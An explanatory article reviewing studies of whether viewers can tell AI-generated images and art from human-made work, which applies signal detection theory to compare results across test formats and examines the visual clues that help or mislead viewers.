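# Why some viewers cannot tell AI-generated art from human art, and what this means for its perceived quality and value

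## What does it mean to tell AI images from human ones?

A text-to-image generator, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or the image tools in ChatGPT, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for that company's products alone. These pictures can look like photographs, oil paintings, ink drawings or digital illustrations. Without a caption, many viewers cannot tell whether a person made them. How many viewers have this trouble, and how badly they do, depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

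An image generator learns from captioned pictures. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network is trained to remove it, using the caption as a guide. After many millions of examples, the network can start from pure noise and remove it in small steps, working towards a picture that fits a new caption. This method is called diffusion, and Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *i1* that most leading systems use a version of it. *LACON* (2026) describes the main alternative, which builds a picture as a sequence of small pieces and predicts each piece from the ones before.

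The captions need not come from people. For their experiments, Zeng and colleagues gathered about 168 million images and had a second AI model write a paragraph about each one. Three of their twelve image collections consisted of other generators' output. Before the public uses a generator, its developers also push it towards pictures that people tend to like. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that keeps visually appealing images for high-resolution training, and a later stage that rewards the generator for aesthetics and portrait quality, among other things.

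The user's share of the work varies widely. One person may type six words and keep whatever appears, while another makes forty versions, keeps one, repaints a hand and adjusts the colours in a photo editor. Because diffusion works step by step, users can also intervene partway or regenerate only one region of an image, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. Even the prompt may not be entirely the user's. Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained on long captions does worse with short prompts, and that having a language model expand the prompt first helps. An illustrator can also paint over a generated background. There is no sharp line between AI and human images, but experimenters need one, so they usually count a picture as AI-made if a generator produced its visible content in response to a person's prompt, whether or not that person then selected among outputs. Experiments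 tend to exclude part-painted hybrids, so the results are a poor guide to them.

Arguments about AI art often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether viewers can identify who made a picture, and a viewer's answer is called a source judgment. The second is which pictures viewers like or rate higher when nobody has told them who made them, which is called blind preference. The third is how much a picture's rating or price changes when viewers are told that an AI made it, which is called the label effect.

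Whether viewers can identify an AI image, how much they like it, and how much they would pay for it are separate questions. A viewer may be unable to pick out the AI image, like it better than the painting beside it, and still offer half as much for it once it is labeled as AI-made. Scholarly work has also blurred these distinctions. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's proposal for an artistic version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. An art program would pass Boden's test if its work was indistinguishable from a human's "and/or" seen as having as much aesthetic value, but a study can easily establish one of these without the other.

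### Scoring a viewer

In a single-picture test, the viewer sees one work at a time and answers "human" or "AI". In a paired test, the viewer sees one AI-made and one human-made picture together and says which is which. The paired test is easier because the viewer knows that exactly one picture is AI-made and can compare the two. Someone scrolling through a website nearly always has to judge each picture on its own, as in the single-picture test.

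Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would give. With equal numbers of AI-made and human-made pictures, chance is 50%. If 80% of the pictures are AI-made, a viewer who answers "AI" every time without looking scores 80%.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that hurt different people. A false positive is a human-made picture that a viewer calls AI-made, which puts the artist under false suspicion. A false negative is an AI-made picture that a viewer calls human-made, which hurts a buyer who wanted a person's work. Two viewers can have the same accuracy while one makes mostly false positives and the other mostly false negatives.

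Psychologists analyze how viewers tell AI images from human ones with signal detection theory, which they first used in studies of perception, for example to test whether a listener could hear a faint tone. The theory assumes that every picture looks AI-like to a viewer to some degree. AI-made pictures look more AI-like on average than human-made ones, but the two groups overlap, since some paintings look synthetic and some generated images look painted. The viewer answers "AI" for every picture above a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance between the viewer's cut-off and the neutral point midway between the averages.

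Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the share of AI-made pictures that viewers call AI, and F the share of human-made pictures that they call AI. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell AI images from human ones. When "AI-made" is the signal, a positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "human", and a negative c means the viewer leans towards "AI".

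Some real figures help here. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the AI Art Turing Test, an online quiz that more than 11,000 people took, and found these rates:

| | Viewers answer "AI" | Viewers answer "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made pictures | 58% | 42% (false negatives) |
| Human-made pictures | 37% (false positives) | 63% |

Putting 0.58 and 0.37 into the formulas gives:

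$$d' = z(0.58) - z(0.37) = 0.20 - (-0.33) \approx 0.53$$

$$c = -\frac{0.20 + (-0.33)}{2} \approx 0.065$$

This is weak sensitivity. The averages sit about half a standard deviation apart, so the two spreads overlap heavily. The criterion shows a slight lean towards "human". In a balanced test, accuracy is the average of 58% and 63%, or about 60%. (Chen and colleagues treat "human-made" as the signal. That flips the sign of c and leaves d′ alone, so anyone comparing criteria across papers has to check the convention.)

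Now take a viewer with the same sensitivity who has grown suspicious and moved the cut-off a long way, to c = −1. This viewer catches 90% of the AI-made pictures but mistakes 77% of the human-made ones for AI, and scores about 56% overall. The shift in cut-off alone has lowered accuracy by four points.

The paired task moves the score in the other direction. It requires no cut-off, because the viewer can simply pick whichever picture looks more AI-like. On average the AI-made picture leads by d′. Both impressions vary, though, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. The probability that the AI-made picture comes out ahead is therefore

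$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.53}{1.41}\right) \approx 0.65$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. One laboratory's 65% and another's 60% may thus describe viewers of identical ability, and nobody should compare scores from the two tests without converting them first.

The conversion assumes that both spreads are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. The rates in this example also pool thousands of people with different cut-offs, which tends to make the pooled d′ lower than a typical individual's. It seems best to read the 65% as a reasonable estimate of how often the same crowd would be right when shown pairs.

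A balanced test is also a poor guide to how much to trust a particular "AI" verdict. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed were AI-made, viewers who judged at the rates in the table would flag 58 of them, along with 333 of the 900 human-made pictures. About 85% of the flagged pictures would be human-made.

### The choice of pictures

Gajewska gave both kinds of test to the same 46 Polish students and graduates of cognitive science or computer science. They scored 75% on five pairs and 46% on three single pictures. Gajewska suggests that pairs are easier because viewers can compare the two pictures. Comparison does help, but by the formulas, an unbiased viewer who scores 75% on pairs should score about 68% on single pictures, so the format explains perhaps seven points of the 29-point gap.

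Most of the remainder probably comes from the pictures, since the two tests used different ones. Only 22% of participants recognised that an image of a melancholy golden retriever in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper, was AI-made. Without that picture, the single-picture average rises from 46% to 59%. By contrast, 93.5% answered correctly when Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* was paired with an AI variation on it, and many of them had presumably seen the Klimt before.

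Before Gajewska made any selection, OpenAI had already chosen which pictures from DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, to post on its social media accounts. Gajewska used these pictures because they were free of errors. Selecting a generator's best outputs, or particular human works, is called curation. The organiser of the AI Art Turing Test also curated the images, screening out those with obvious defects. An experimenter can raise viewers' accuracy by leaving in images with garbled lettering and six-fingered hands, or lower it by removing them.

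Researchers can reasonably use either a random sample of AI images or a curated set. A random sample shows what the software typically makes, while a curated set shows what people choose to share. The curated set is closer to what buyers see, since sellers rarely post their failures. But a statement such as "people can spot AI art 60% of the time" has no definite meaning unless we know where both the AI and the human-made pictures came from.

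### Two early experiments

Research of this kind began with *Human or Machine* (Noll, 1966), which compared a single pair of pictures. Noll programmed a computer at Bell Telephone Laboratories to imitate Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917), a rough circle of short black bars, vertical and horizontal. The program placed bars at random, varied their length and width within limits, and shortened the ones near the top as Mondrian had. Noll adjusted it by trial and error until the overall effect was similar. He then showed 100 people, nearly all of them employees of the laboratories, photocopies of both pictures so that print quality would not reveal which one the computer had made.

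Only 28% of participants correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it to the Mondrian. Guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers, so most participants saw a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The Mondrian was more orderly, and the non-technical staff in particular expected order from a machine and randomness from a creative human. Only 13% of them chose correctly, compared with 35% of the technical staff.

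Noll asked about preference and identification separately, and found no association between the answers. The order of the questions made no difference either, so knowing that a computer had made one of the pictures did not seem to prejudice anyone. However, with only a hundred people and one pair of pictures, the study could easily have missed a modest link, and Noll warned that artists, or people less used to technology, might have responded differently.

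Noll also acknowledged that the word "machine" needed qualifying, since people had conceived both patterns and the computer only carried out a program. In *AI and Art*, Schubbach goes further and argues that "human or machine" could look like a straightforward choice only after a lot of human work had gone into the experiment and then disappeared from view.

By 2017 the software could learn from paintings instead of following rules for making them. In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a Creative Adversarial Network on some 75,000 images of paintings from the fifteenth century onwards. An adversarial network contains a generator, which produces pictures, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those pictures from real ones. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Elgammal and colleagues added a reward for pictures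 that the discriminator classified as art but could not assign to an established style such as Baroque or Cubism. The output was mostly abstract. The system did not use prompts, so it is a predecessor of today's generators rather than an early example of one.

Elgammal and colleagues showed eighteen online workers one picture at a time and asked whether an artist or a computer had made it. The workers answered "artist" for 53% of the AI-generated images, 85% of a set of Abstract Expressionist paintings, and 41% of a set from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The researchers concluded that people could not distinguish the generated art from the work of contemporary artists at top fairs.

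How well viewers tell the network's images from human art depends on which human art is used for comparison. With "AI-made" as the signal, d′ is about −0.30 against the Art Basel set, which means that viewers called the human works AI-made more often than they did the network's images. Against the Abstract Expressionists, d′ is about +0.96, far better than the crowd's result in the AI Art Turing Test. The viewers and the network's images are the same in both calculations. Elgammal and colleagues had also removed Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes because they thought these might bias the answers. This control is defensible when the machine's output is abstract, but it also removes two of the more obvious signs of a human hand.

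Viewers' answers also depended on when they were asked who had made the picture. In a second experiment, Elgammal and colleagues first asked about liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity, hoping this would make the answers less random. Viewers then mistook the network's images for an artist's work more often, 75% of the time compared with 53% before.

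## How often do ordinary viewers get it right?

In most recent tests, people with no special training correctly identify pictures as AI-generated or human-made between 54% and 72% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences in test format and in the pictures the experimenters chose. There are fewer tests on paintings and illustrations than on photographs, but their results mostly agree more closely.

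### The AI Art Turing Test

In the largest of the tests on art, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers in the autumn of 2024 to sort fifty pictures into human-made and AI-made. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the results. He had planned to use forty pictures, with five human-made and five AI-made in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. AI hobbyists sent in more good images than he expected, so he raised the total to fifty, with 24 human-made and 26 AI-made.

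The human-made pictures ranged from a fifteenth-century panel of Saint Anthony to a Basquiat skull and recent digital illustrations. According to Alexander's published attributions, 17 of the 26 AI-made pictures came from two readers of the blog, Ryan Wise and Jack Galler, so the results partly measure how well those two people write prompts and choose among outputs.

Alexander made the test hard on purpose. He excluded AI images that had visible defects, the "house style" of OpenAI's DALL-E generator, which he thought everyone already recognised, or colour and lighting that few human artists would have the patience for. Among human works, he avoided legible text, complicated wrestling-like poses and pop art, because generators handled these badly and viewers could have inferred that a human made them. He concluded that people have a hard time identifying AI art from subtle differences in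 style and quality, and that in real life they will usually have other clues. This seems right, and the same readers would probably have scored higher on a random sample of AI images from 2024.

The median score was 60% and the mean 60.6%. Chen and colleagues counted 11,123 participants and 542,208 judgments in the full response file. A typical participant got thirty pictures right, five more than guessing would give on average. About one in ten people would do that well by guessing, so most participants could not have shown from their own score that they had any ability. Across half a million judgments, however, luck is not a plausible explanation for the group's small advantage.

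It is less clear how far the result applies to other people. The participants were volunteers who read a blog that often discusses AI, and many knew some of the pictures. Of the 9,152 people in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, 4,704 had seen none of the fifty before, so up to half may have recognised at least one. One human-made picture was an illustration from the Warhammer games, and some readers identified it by its accurate symbols. Alexander wrote that he would have disqualified it if he had known. Five people scored 49 out of 50, which is far better than luck would explain, but participants could have looked pictures up during the online quiz.

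Alexander also wrote that AI artists had passed the Turing test "with room to spare", because viewers took the average AI picture for human 40% of the time (Chen and colleagues compute 42%) and he treated a prediction by Turing as a recommended pass mark of 30% of people fooled. Turing had predicted that by the end of the century, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of conversation. Gajewska reports the remark as a prediction, but then tests her own participants' scores against 70% as if it were a threshold. She also notes that later writers have preferred a threshold of 50%, at which people confuse human and machine equally often. Alexander's AI pictures fall short of that threshold.

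Neither threshold is much use here, because a viewer who called everything human would be fooled by every AI picture. Alexander's readers called the human-made pictures human 63% of the time, more often than they did the AI pictures, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

### Newer generators

Every AI image in Alexander's test dates from 2024 or earlier, but the research group Epoch AI has figures that cover a longer stretch of development. Emberson and Das (2026) reported that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Their short statistical piece, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, appeared in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series in December 2026.

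Emberson and Das describe 54% as close to chance. On the natural reading, though, both figures are hit rates, meaning the share of AI images that people called AI, and a hit rate of 54% amounts to guessing only if the same people also call about 54% of human-made pictures AI. Suppose instead that they wrongly accuse 37% of human-made pictures, as Alexander's readers did. Then:

$$d' = z(0.54) - z(0.37) \approx 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43$$

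That would be only a little below the 0.53 of Alexander's readers.

The fall from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret than either number alone. If viewers judge old and new AI images mixed together with human-made ones, they apply the same cut-off to all of them. There is then a single false-positive rate, F, and it cancels:

$$d'_{\text{old}} - d'_{\text{new}} = [z(0.71) - z(F)] - [z(0.54) - z(F)] \approx 0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45$$

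On that assumption, viewers' sensitivity has fallen by nearly half a standard deviation, almost as much as Alexander's readers had in total. If different people judged the old and new images, or judged them in different years, F may have changed, which would make the subtraction invalid. People who have grown used to AI images may simply be quicker or slower to suspect that an image is AI-generated.

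The study also compares one company's early models with recent models in general, so some of the difference may come from the companies rather than the age of the models. Both percentages combine paintings and photographs, so 54% is not a score for art alone.

*Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, by the market-research firm Conjointly, found a similar pattern when it compared 310 US adults surveyed in October 2024 with a comparable group from June 2023. The share who felt confident or extremely confident of telling AI images from real photographs rose from 31% to 42%, but the share who got at least 70% of the pictures right fell. In 2024, nobody got them all right. Because this is a small commercial survey, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

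### Photographs

Much of the evidence on ordinary viewers concerns photographs. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analyses the biggest collection, which comes from Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. More than 12,500 people around the world made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

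According to PC Gamer, each participant saw about 22 pictures from a bank that included 350 real images and 700 from diffusion models. If the quiz drew evenly from such a bank, two thirds of the pictures would be AI-made, and a player who always answered "AI" would score about 67%, five points better than the actual players. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports 63% accuracy on the AI images alone. To score 62% overall, players must have been right on roughly 60% of the real images, whatever the mix. That puts d′ at about 0.6, slightly above Alexander's readers.

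The quiz images that fooled players most often, 55% of the time, came from generative adversarial networks, the older technique behind the 2017 art experiment by Elgammal and colleagues. PetaPixel quotes the quiz researchers as explaining that the look of an image depends more on the generator's training data than on its architecture. An older system that makes one kind of picture very well can therefore fool more people than a newer system that makes many kinds.

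*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports much lower scores. Pavão took real photographs of men and women from a large public collection, used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, and kept the most realistic of several results for each prompt. The final set held 120 images, and 165 people completed 233 sessions of twenty images each. They averaged 53.8% correct, with 55.8% on the real photographs and 51.8% on the AI-generated ones, which works out to a d′ of about 0.19.

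Compared with Microsoft's quiz, Pavão used a newer generator, showed only people, and picked the most convincing outputs by hand. Showing only people should have raised scores, since Microsoft's players did best on portraits. That leaves the generator and the selection to explain the difference in scores, and the data cannot separate their effects. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because Pavão reports that many of the rejected images still looked artificial or stylised. Pavão defends the selection on the grounds that people who share such images online also pick their best ones.

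The title of Pavão's paper is a slight overstatement. The average score of 53.8% was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, but the difference was about four standard errors. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, whereas guessing on twenty pictures would produce about 11. This extra variation suggests that some participants had a modest ability to tell the pictures apart and that others had none. Since Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks, the sample probably had a larger share of people familiar with AI than the public does.

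Youngblood's *Study*, a marketer's account of a survey of 4,016 Americans, used pairs of pictures instead of single ones. Youngblood made five AI versions of each subject with tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Grok 3, chose one, and set it beside a real photograph. People picked out the AI image 71.6% of the time. Pairs are easier to judge than single pictures. A score of 71.6% on pairs corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.81, and an unbiased viewer with that sensitivity would get about 66% on single pictures. The format therefore accounts for most of the ten-point gap between this result and Microsoft's 62%. News coverage treated the two results as very different. DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren’t Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows* called 71.6% "pretty impressive", whereas PC Gamer had called 62% "pretty bleak".

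The remaining four points could easily come from the subjects of Youngblood's images, some of which people can check against memory. Nearly 80% chose correctly between a real launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket and an AI version, and Youngblood says every generator got the rocket wrong. People scored higher than any of these results in research led by Matthew Groh at Northwestern University, where they judged about five images in six correctly, according to Kellogg Insight.

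Tests with photographs probably show how format, selection and subject affect scores on paintings too, but they are poor evidence of how well people will do on art. A photograph records a scene that existed, so a viewer can look for shadows that fall the wrong way or a rocket with the wrong fins. Viewers can't check the white blob by Joan Miró in Alexander's test against the world this way. Painters also bend anatomy and perspective on purpose, and viewers bring expectations about style to a painting that they do not bring to a snapshot. People mostly want to know whether what a photograph shows really happened, but with a painting they want to know whether a person made it, and an invented scene is not evidence either way.

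### Other tests on paintings and illustration

The most recent test on art, *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), included only 33 participants, all American high-school students on visual-arts courses. They viewed six human-made and six AI-made works. They were right 59.8% of the time overall and exactly 50% of the time on the AI works, which Razak describes as equivalent to random guessing.

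That description misreads the result. To reach 59.8% overall, the students must have been right on about 70% of the human-made works. They therefore answered "AI" for half of the AI pictures and for only 30% of the human ones, and a guesser would not produce that difference. Their d′ is about 0.51, practically the same as that of Alexander's readers. The students simply leaned further towards "human". (Razak's participants had some art training, so they are not quite ordinary viewers, but they were hardly experts.)

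A third test, summarised by Gajewska, gave almost the same result. Ragot, Martin and Cojean (2020) found that viewers recognised 66% of human-made paintings and 56% of AI-made ones, for a d′ of about 0.56. The experiment predates the public release of text-to-image generators. Viewers did better on portraits (69%) than on landscapes (53%), as Microsoft's players did with photographs five years later.

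The agreement between studies on a sensitivity of about 0.5 is probably something of a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that people's sensitivity to AI art stayed the same while generators improved. Each team chose its pictures differently, and researchers tend to choose pictures that make an interesting test, because they learn little from a picture that everyone gets right. Chen and colleagues also cite three earlier studies of paintings, including one by Grassini and Koivisto, in which viewers scored at or near chance.

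Accuracy varies far more between individual pictures than between whole tests. In Alexander's test, 9% of participants mistook the AI-made *Ancient Gate* for human work and 83% mistook the AI-made *Paris Scene*, excluding those who had named the picture in question as their favourite. For Pavão's images, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% to 87%. Gajewska's students scored 94% on her easiest pair and exactly 50% on her hardest, which paired a DALL-E 2 portrait of a dog in a spacesuit with a human artist's painting of a cat.

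This limits what any one test can establish. If accuracy varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which seems plausible given those ranges, the average over n randomly chosen pictures has a standard error of 20/√n points from the choice of pictures alone. That is about 3 points for Alexander's fifty pictures, 6 for Razak's twelve, and 12 for the three that Gajewska showed singly. Testing eleven thousand people measures the average for Alexander's fifty pictures very precisely, but it doesn't show how people would have done on another fifty. The viewers who averaged 46% in Gajewska's test could therefore be as able as those who averaged 60% in Alexander's.

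### "Cannot tell" or "can tell only weakly"

The table lists the main tests in order of publication. The last column gives each score as d′, where the published rates allow the conversion, so that single-picture and paired tests can be compared.

| Study | Date | Generator | Task | Viewers | Score | d′ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Autumn 2024 | Various, up to 2024 | Single artworks | 11,123 blog readers | 60.6% | 0.53 |
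| Gajewska | 2025 | DALL-E 2 | Five pairs, mostly art | 46 Polish students and graduates | 75% | 0.96 |
| Gajewska | 2025 | DALL-E 2 | Three single pictures | The same 46 | 46% | −0.14 |
| Roca and colleagues | 2025 | Various, including older adversarial networks | Single photographs | Over 12,500 quiz players | 62% | 0.6 |
| Youngblood | 2025 | Midjourney, DALL-E, Grok 3 and others | Pairs of photographs | 4,016 US adults | 71.6% | 0.81 |
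| Pavão | December 2025 | Midjourney v7 | Single photographs of people | 165 volunteers | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Razak | July 2026 | – | Single artworks | 33 high-school art students | 59.8% | 0.51 |
| Emberson and Das | December 2026 | Early Midjourney; models since 2025 | Identifying AI images | US adults | 71%; 54% | – |

Ordinary viewers can tell AI art from human art, but only weakly. In the larger tests, they reliably call AI-made pictures "AI" more often than human-made ones, whereas the two rates would be equal if they could not tell at all. Their advantage over guessing is too small to be of much use to someone looking at one picture, and most people are confidently wrong about some pictures, such as *Paris Scene*.

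Pavão's d′ of 0.19 for hand-picked photographs of people from a 2025 generator is close enough to zero that "cannot tell" is a reasonable shorthand. The same may be becoming true of art. The only large test on art in the table is two years old. If viewers' sensitivity to paintings has followed Epoch AI's trend even partway, the same readers would probably score between 50% and 60% on a new set of pictures that Alexander chose just as carefully.

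## Which clues mislead them?

A clue helps viewers only if it is more common in one kind of picture than in the other and they know which kind it indicates. Many of the clues people rely on are either shared by AI-made and human-made pictures or are real differences that people attribute to the wrong kind.

### Style

Participants in the AI Art Turing Test judged pictures by their style, even though Alexander had warned them not to call a picture human just because it looked like an oil painting, or AI-made just because it looked digital. According to Astral Codex Ten, they called about 75% of nineteenth-century pictures human but only 31% of digital ones, in figures adjusted as if half the pictures in each style were AI-made.

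The real mix within each style was close to half and half, which makes style nearly worthless as a clue. Suppose a viewer looks at nothing else and calls 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human. The 75% then applies equally to the AI-made and the human-made ones, so the viewer is right about 75% of the human-made pictures and 25% of the AI-made ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) = 0.50$$

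For digital pictures, ½(0.31) + ½(0.69) is also 0.50. Any other percentage gives the same answer, so a viewer who judges by style alone cannot do better than guessing in a balanced set.

Participants averaged about 60%, so they must also have used something other than style. Chen and colleagues published the share of people who judged each of the fifty pictures human, and they sorted the pictures into four clusters according to which ones the same people tended to call human. One cluster holds 18 pictures, most of them digital illustrations. Averaging the published shares for that cluster and for the other 32 pictures gives:

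| | AI-made pictures called AI | Human-made pictures called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mostly digital pictures | 77% | 58% | 0.54 | −0.47 |
| The other 32 pictures | 45% | 28% | 0.44 | +0.35 |

Sensitivity is about the same in both groups, but the cut-off differs by about 0.8 standard deviations. Style seems to change how suspicious viewers are but hardly affect how well they can tell AI art from human art. This hurts digital artists, since participants called more than half of their pictures AI-made. The worst case was *Victorian Megaship* by Mitchell Stuart, which 84% of participants attributed to AI.

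Of the other three clusters, one contains 17 pictures, all human-made, and the other two contain 11 and 4, all AI-made. Chen and colleagues built the clusters from people's judgments, without using the right answers. So outside digital art, people who correctly called one AI-made picture AI tended to be right about the others too, which suggests that some viewers had a clue that worked. Recognition probably explains part of this, because someone who knows Basquiat's skull is more likely to know the Paul Klee as well. The clusters don't show what any other clue might have been.

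Before text-to-image generators existed, viewers had a different stereotype of computer art. In *Putting the Art in Artificial*, Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues (2018) showed 65 people thirty computer-generated works and thirty human-made ones. Half the works in each group were abstract. People called the representational works man-made 73% of the time and the abstract ones 52% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 52.5%. The researchers suspect that people associated computers with the well-known geometric art of the 1960s. This is a guess, but it fits Noll's 1966 finding that people expected order from a machine.

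When Chamberlain and colleagues asked people how they had decided, few mentioned subject matter, even though it had clearly affected their answers. They said that visible brushstrokes suggested a human, and that artificial colours and straight, regular lines suggested a computer. The researchers also measured the directions of the lines and edges in each picture. People were more likely to call a picture man-made when its lines ran in many directions, but computer-generated and human-made works did not differ detectably on this measure. People were responding consistently to a real visual property that had nothing to do with the answer. (The researchers had matched the two sets for medium and content, so line direction might be a better clue among unmatched pictures.)

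### Visible errors

Looking for mistakes was a good way to spot pictures from early generators, because human artists rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of AI-made pictures and 1% of human-made ones contain a mangled hand. In a test with equal numbers of each, a viewer who answers "AI" only when a hand is mangled will be right about 30% of the AI-made pictures and 99% of the human-made ones, or 64.5% overall. If better generators or stricter curation reduce the 30% to 3%, the score falls to 51%. If the viewer also mistakes odd details for machine errors, and so labels 10% of the human-made pictures "AI", it falls to 46.5%, which is worse than guessing.

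Both kinds of change have happened to some extent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment by Högemann and colleagues on images of landscapes, architecture and interiors, in which people detected far fewer of the images from more advanced models. Alexander's screening removed many of the remaining errors from his test.

Some of Alexander's human-made pictures also seemed to contain errors. Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827) shows a temple with the letters "OMHP", which spell Homer in Greek but look like gibberish to an English reader. About 60% of participants called the painting AI-made. Alexander blames the lettering. He is probably right, but nobody tested a version without it. A few participants also complained that the anatomy in Giovanni Girolamo Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ* was so bad that an AI must have made it, though most people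 called that painting human-made.

After the test, participants chose their main strategy from a list. Chen and colleagues report the average accuracy of each group:

| Main strategy | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for textural tells | 2,054 | 62.3% |
| Looked for minor errors, such as hands | 3,703 | 61.9% |
| Judged good or creative art as human | 1,209 | 59.3% |
| Guessed which themes humans would paint | 1,396 | 58.9% |
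| Judged technically impressive art as human | 182 | 58.7% |
| Judged technically impressive art as AI | 477 | 58.5% |

People who looked closely at texture or errors scored about three percentage points higher than the rest, or one and a half pictures out of fifty. The groups are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be luck. The result for errors is a little surprising, because Alexander had removed the obvious ones from the test. Participants may have found subtler ones. More careful people may also be more likely to look for errors and score better for other reasons. Chen and colleagues did not assign strategies at random, so the table can't show whether looking for errors itself raised scores.

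The people in the last two rows interpreted technical skill in opposite ways. If skill were a useful sign of either source, one group should have outscored the other. Their scores were practically identical, so skill was probably a useless clue in this set, and both groups must have relied on something else to do better than guessing.

For six of the pictures, participants could also explain their answers in a sentence, and 8,862 of them wrote 49,268 explanations, which Chen and colleagues searched for keywords. Half of all the explanations were for "human" answers. Words about technical faults, such as hands, errors and inconsistencies, appeared in 13.9% of explanations, and only 33% of those were for "human" answers. Phrases such as "too perfect" or "too smooth" appeared in only 1.4%, of which 28% were for "human" answers. Words suggesting that the artist had done something deliberately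 appeared in 2.9%, of which 68% were for "human" answers. Explanations containing words of praise were also usually for "human" answers, so some viewers apparently treat their own liking for a picture as a clue that a person made it.

This coding has serious limits. Its categories together cover at most 26% of the explanations, and the percentages concern which answer people gave, whether or not it was right. Viewers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same observation because they have different ideas of what AI can do. One participant judged a picture human because of "perspective mistakes that I don't think a machine would make", which the keyword search counted as a technical fault. Others judged pictures human because they looked "too boring for an AI" or too symmetrical for one.

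### Where the errors are, and how long people look

Much better evidence about errors comes from photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a Northwestern experiment, led by Matthew Groh, in which 50,444 website visitors gave 749,828 answers. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. People correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones. Both figures are close to three in four, lower than the roughly five in six that Kellogg Insight reported.

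That gives a d′ of about 1.35, well above the results of Microsoft's quiz, Youngblood's survey and Pavão's test, even though the researchers excluded images that more than 90% of people got right. One likely reason is that the website gave the correct answer after every image, so people could learn from each one.

Kamali and colleagues divide the faults in AI images into five types:

- **Anatomical:** extra fingers, long necks, merged bodies.
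- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, or a glossy, cinematic look.
- **Functional:** objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket. Garbled text also belongs here.
- **Physical:** shadows or reflections that do not fit the scene.
- **Sociocultural:** unlikely behaviour or historical mistakes, such as soldiers in the wrong uniform.

The researchers then looked for these faults in the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of people had identified, and found functional faults in 59%, anatomical ones in 51% and stylistic ones in 39%. Among visitors' comments, 61% mentioned anatomy, 30% style and only 21% functional faults. This suggests that people pay too much attention to bodies and too little to objects, although some difference would be expected anyway, because the comments covered all the images, including those with obviously deformed hands,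 while the researchers examined only the harder ones. The comments were also sorted by a language model, GPT-3.5, which adds some error.

Accuracy was nearly the same for the three common types of fault (anatomical, stylistic and functional), between 64% and 65%. However, accuracy was close to chance, between 40% and 60%, for a third of the images with functional faults, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical or stylistic faults. Some images were hard to identify even with several faults. Only 38% of people recognized that an image with a malformed hand, an impossible table and an unnaturally soft face was AI-generated.

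The experiment also varied how long people could look. After the first five images, the website randomly limited each new image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Accuracy on AI images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, then levelled off. Since the time limits were random, the longer viewing must have caused the improvement.

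The difference may arise because a long look at an AI image may reveal a decisive error, while nothing in a real photograph can prove that it is real. Extra time also helped most with functional faults, which tend to appear away from the main subject. For one picture of a group of people, accuracy rose from 27% after one second of viewing to 70% after twenty.

It isn't clear how far this applies to art, where an odd detail may be deliberate. Alexander's participants could look for as long as they liked and still averaged 60%.

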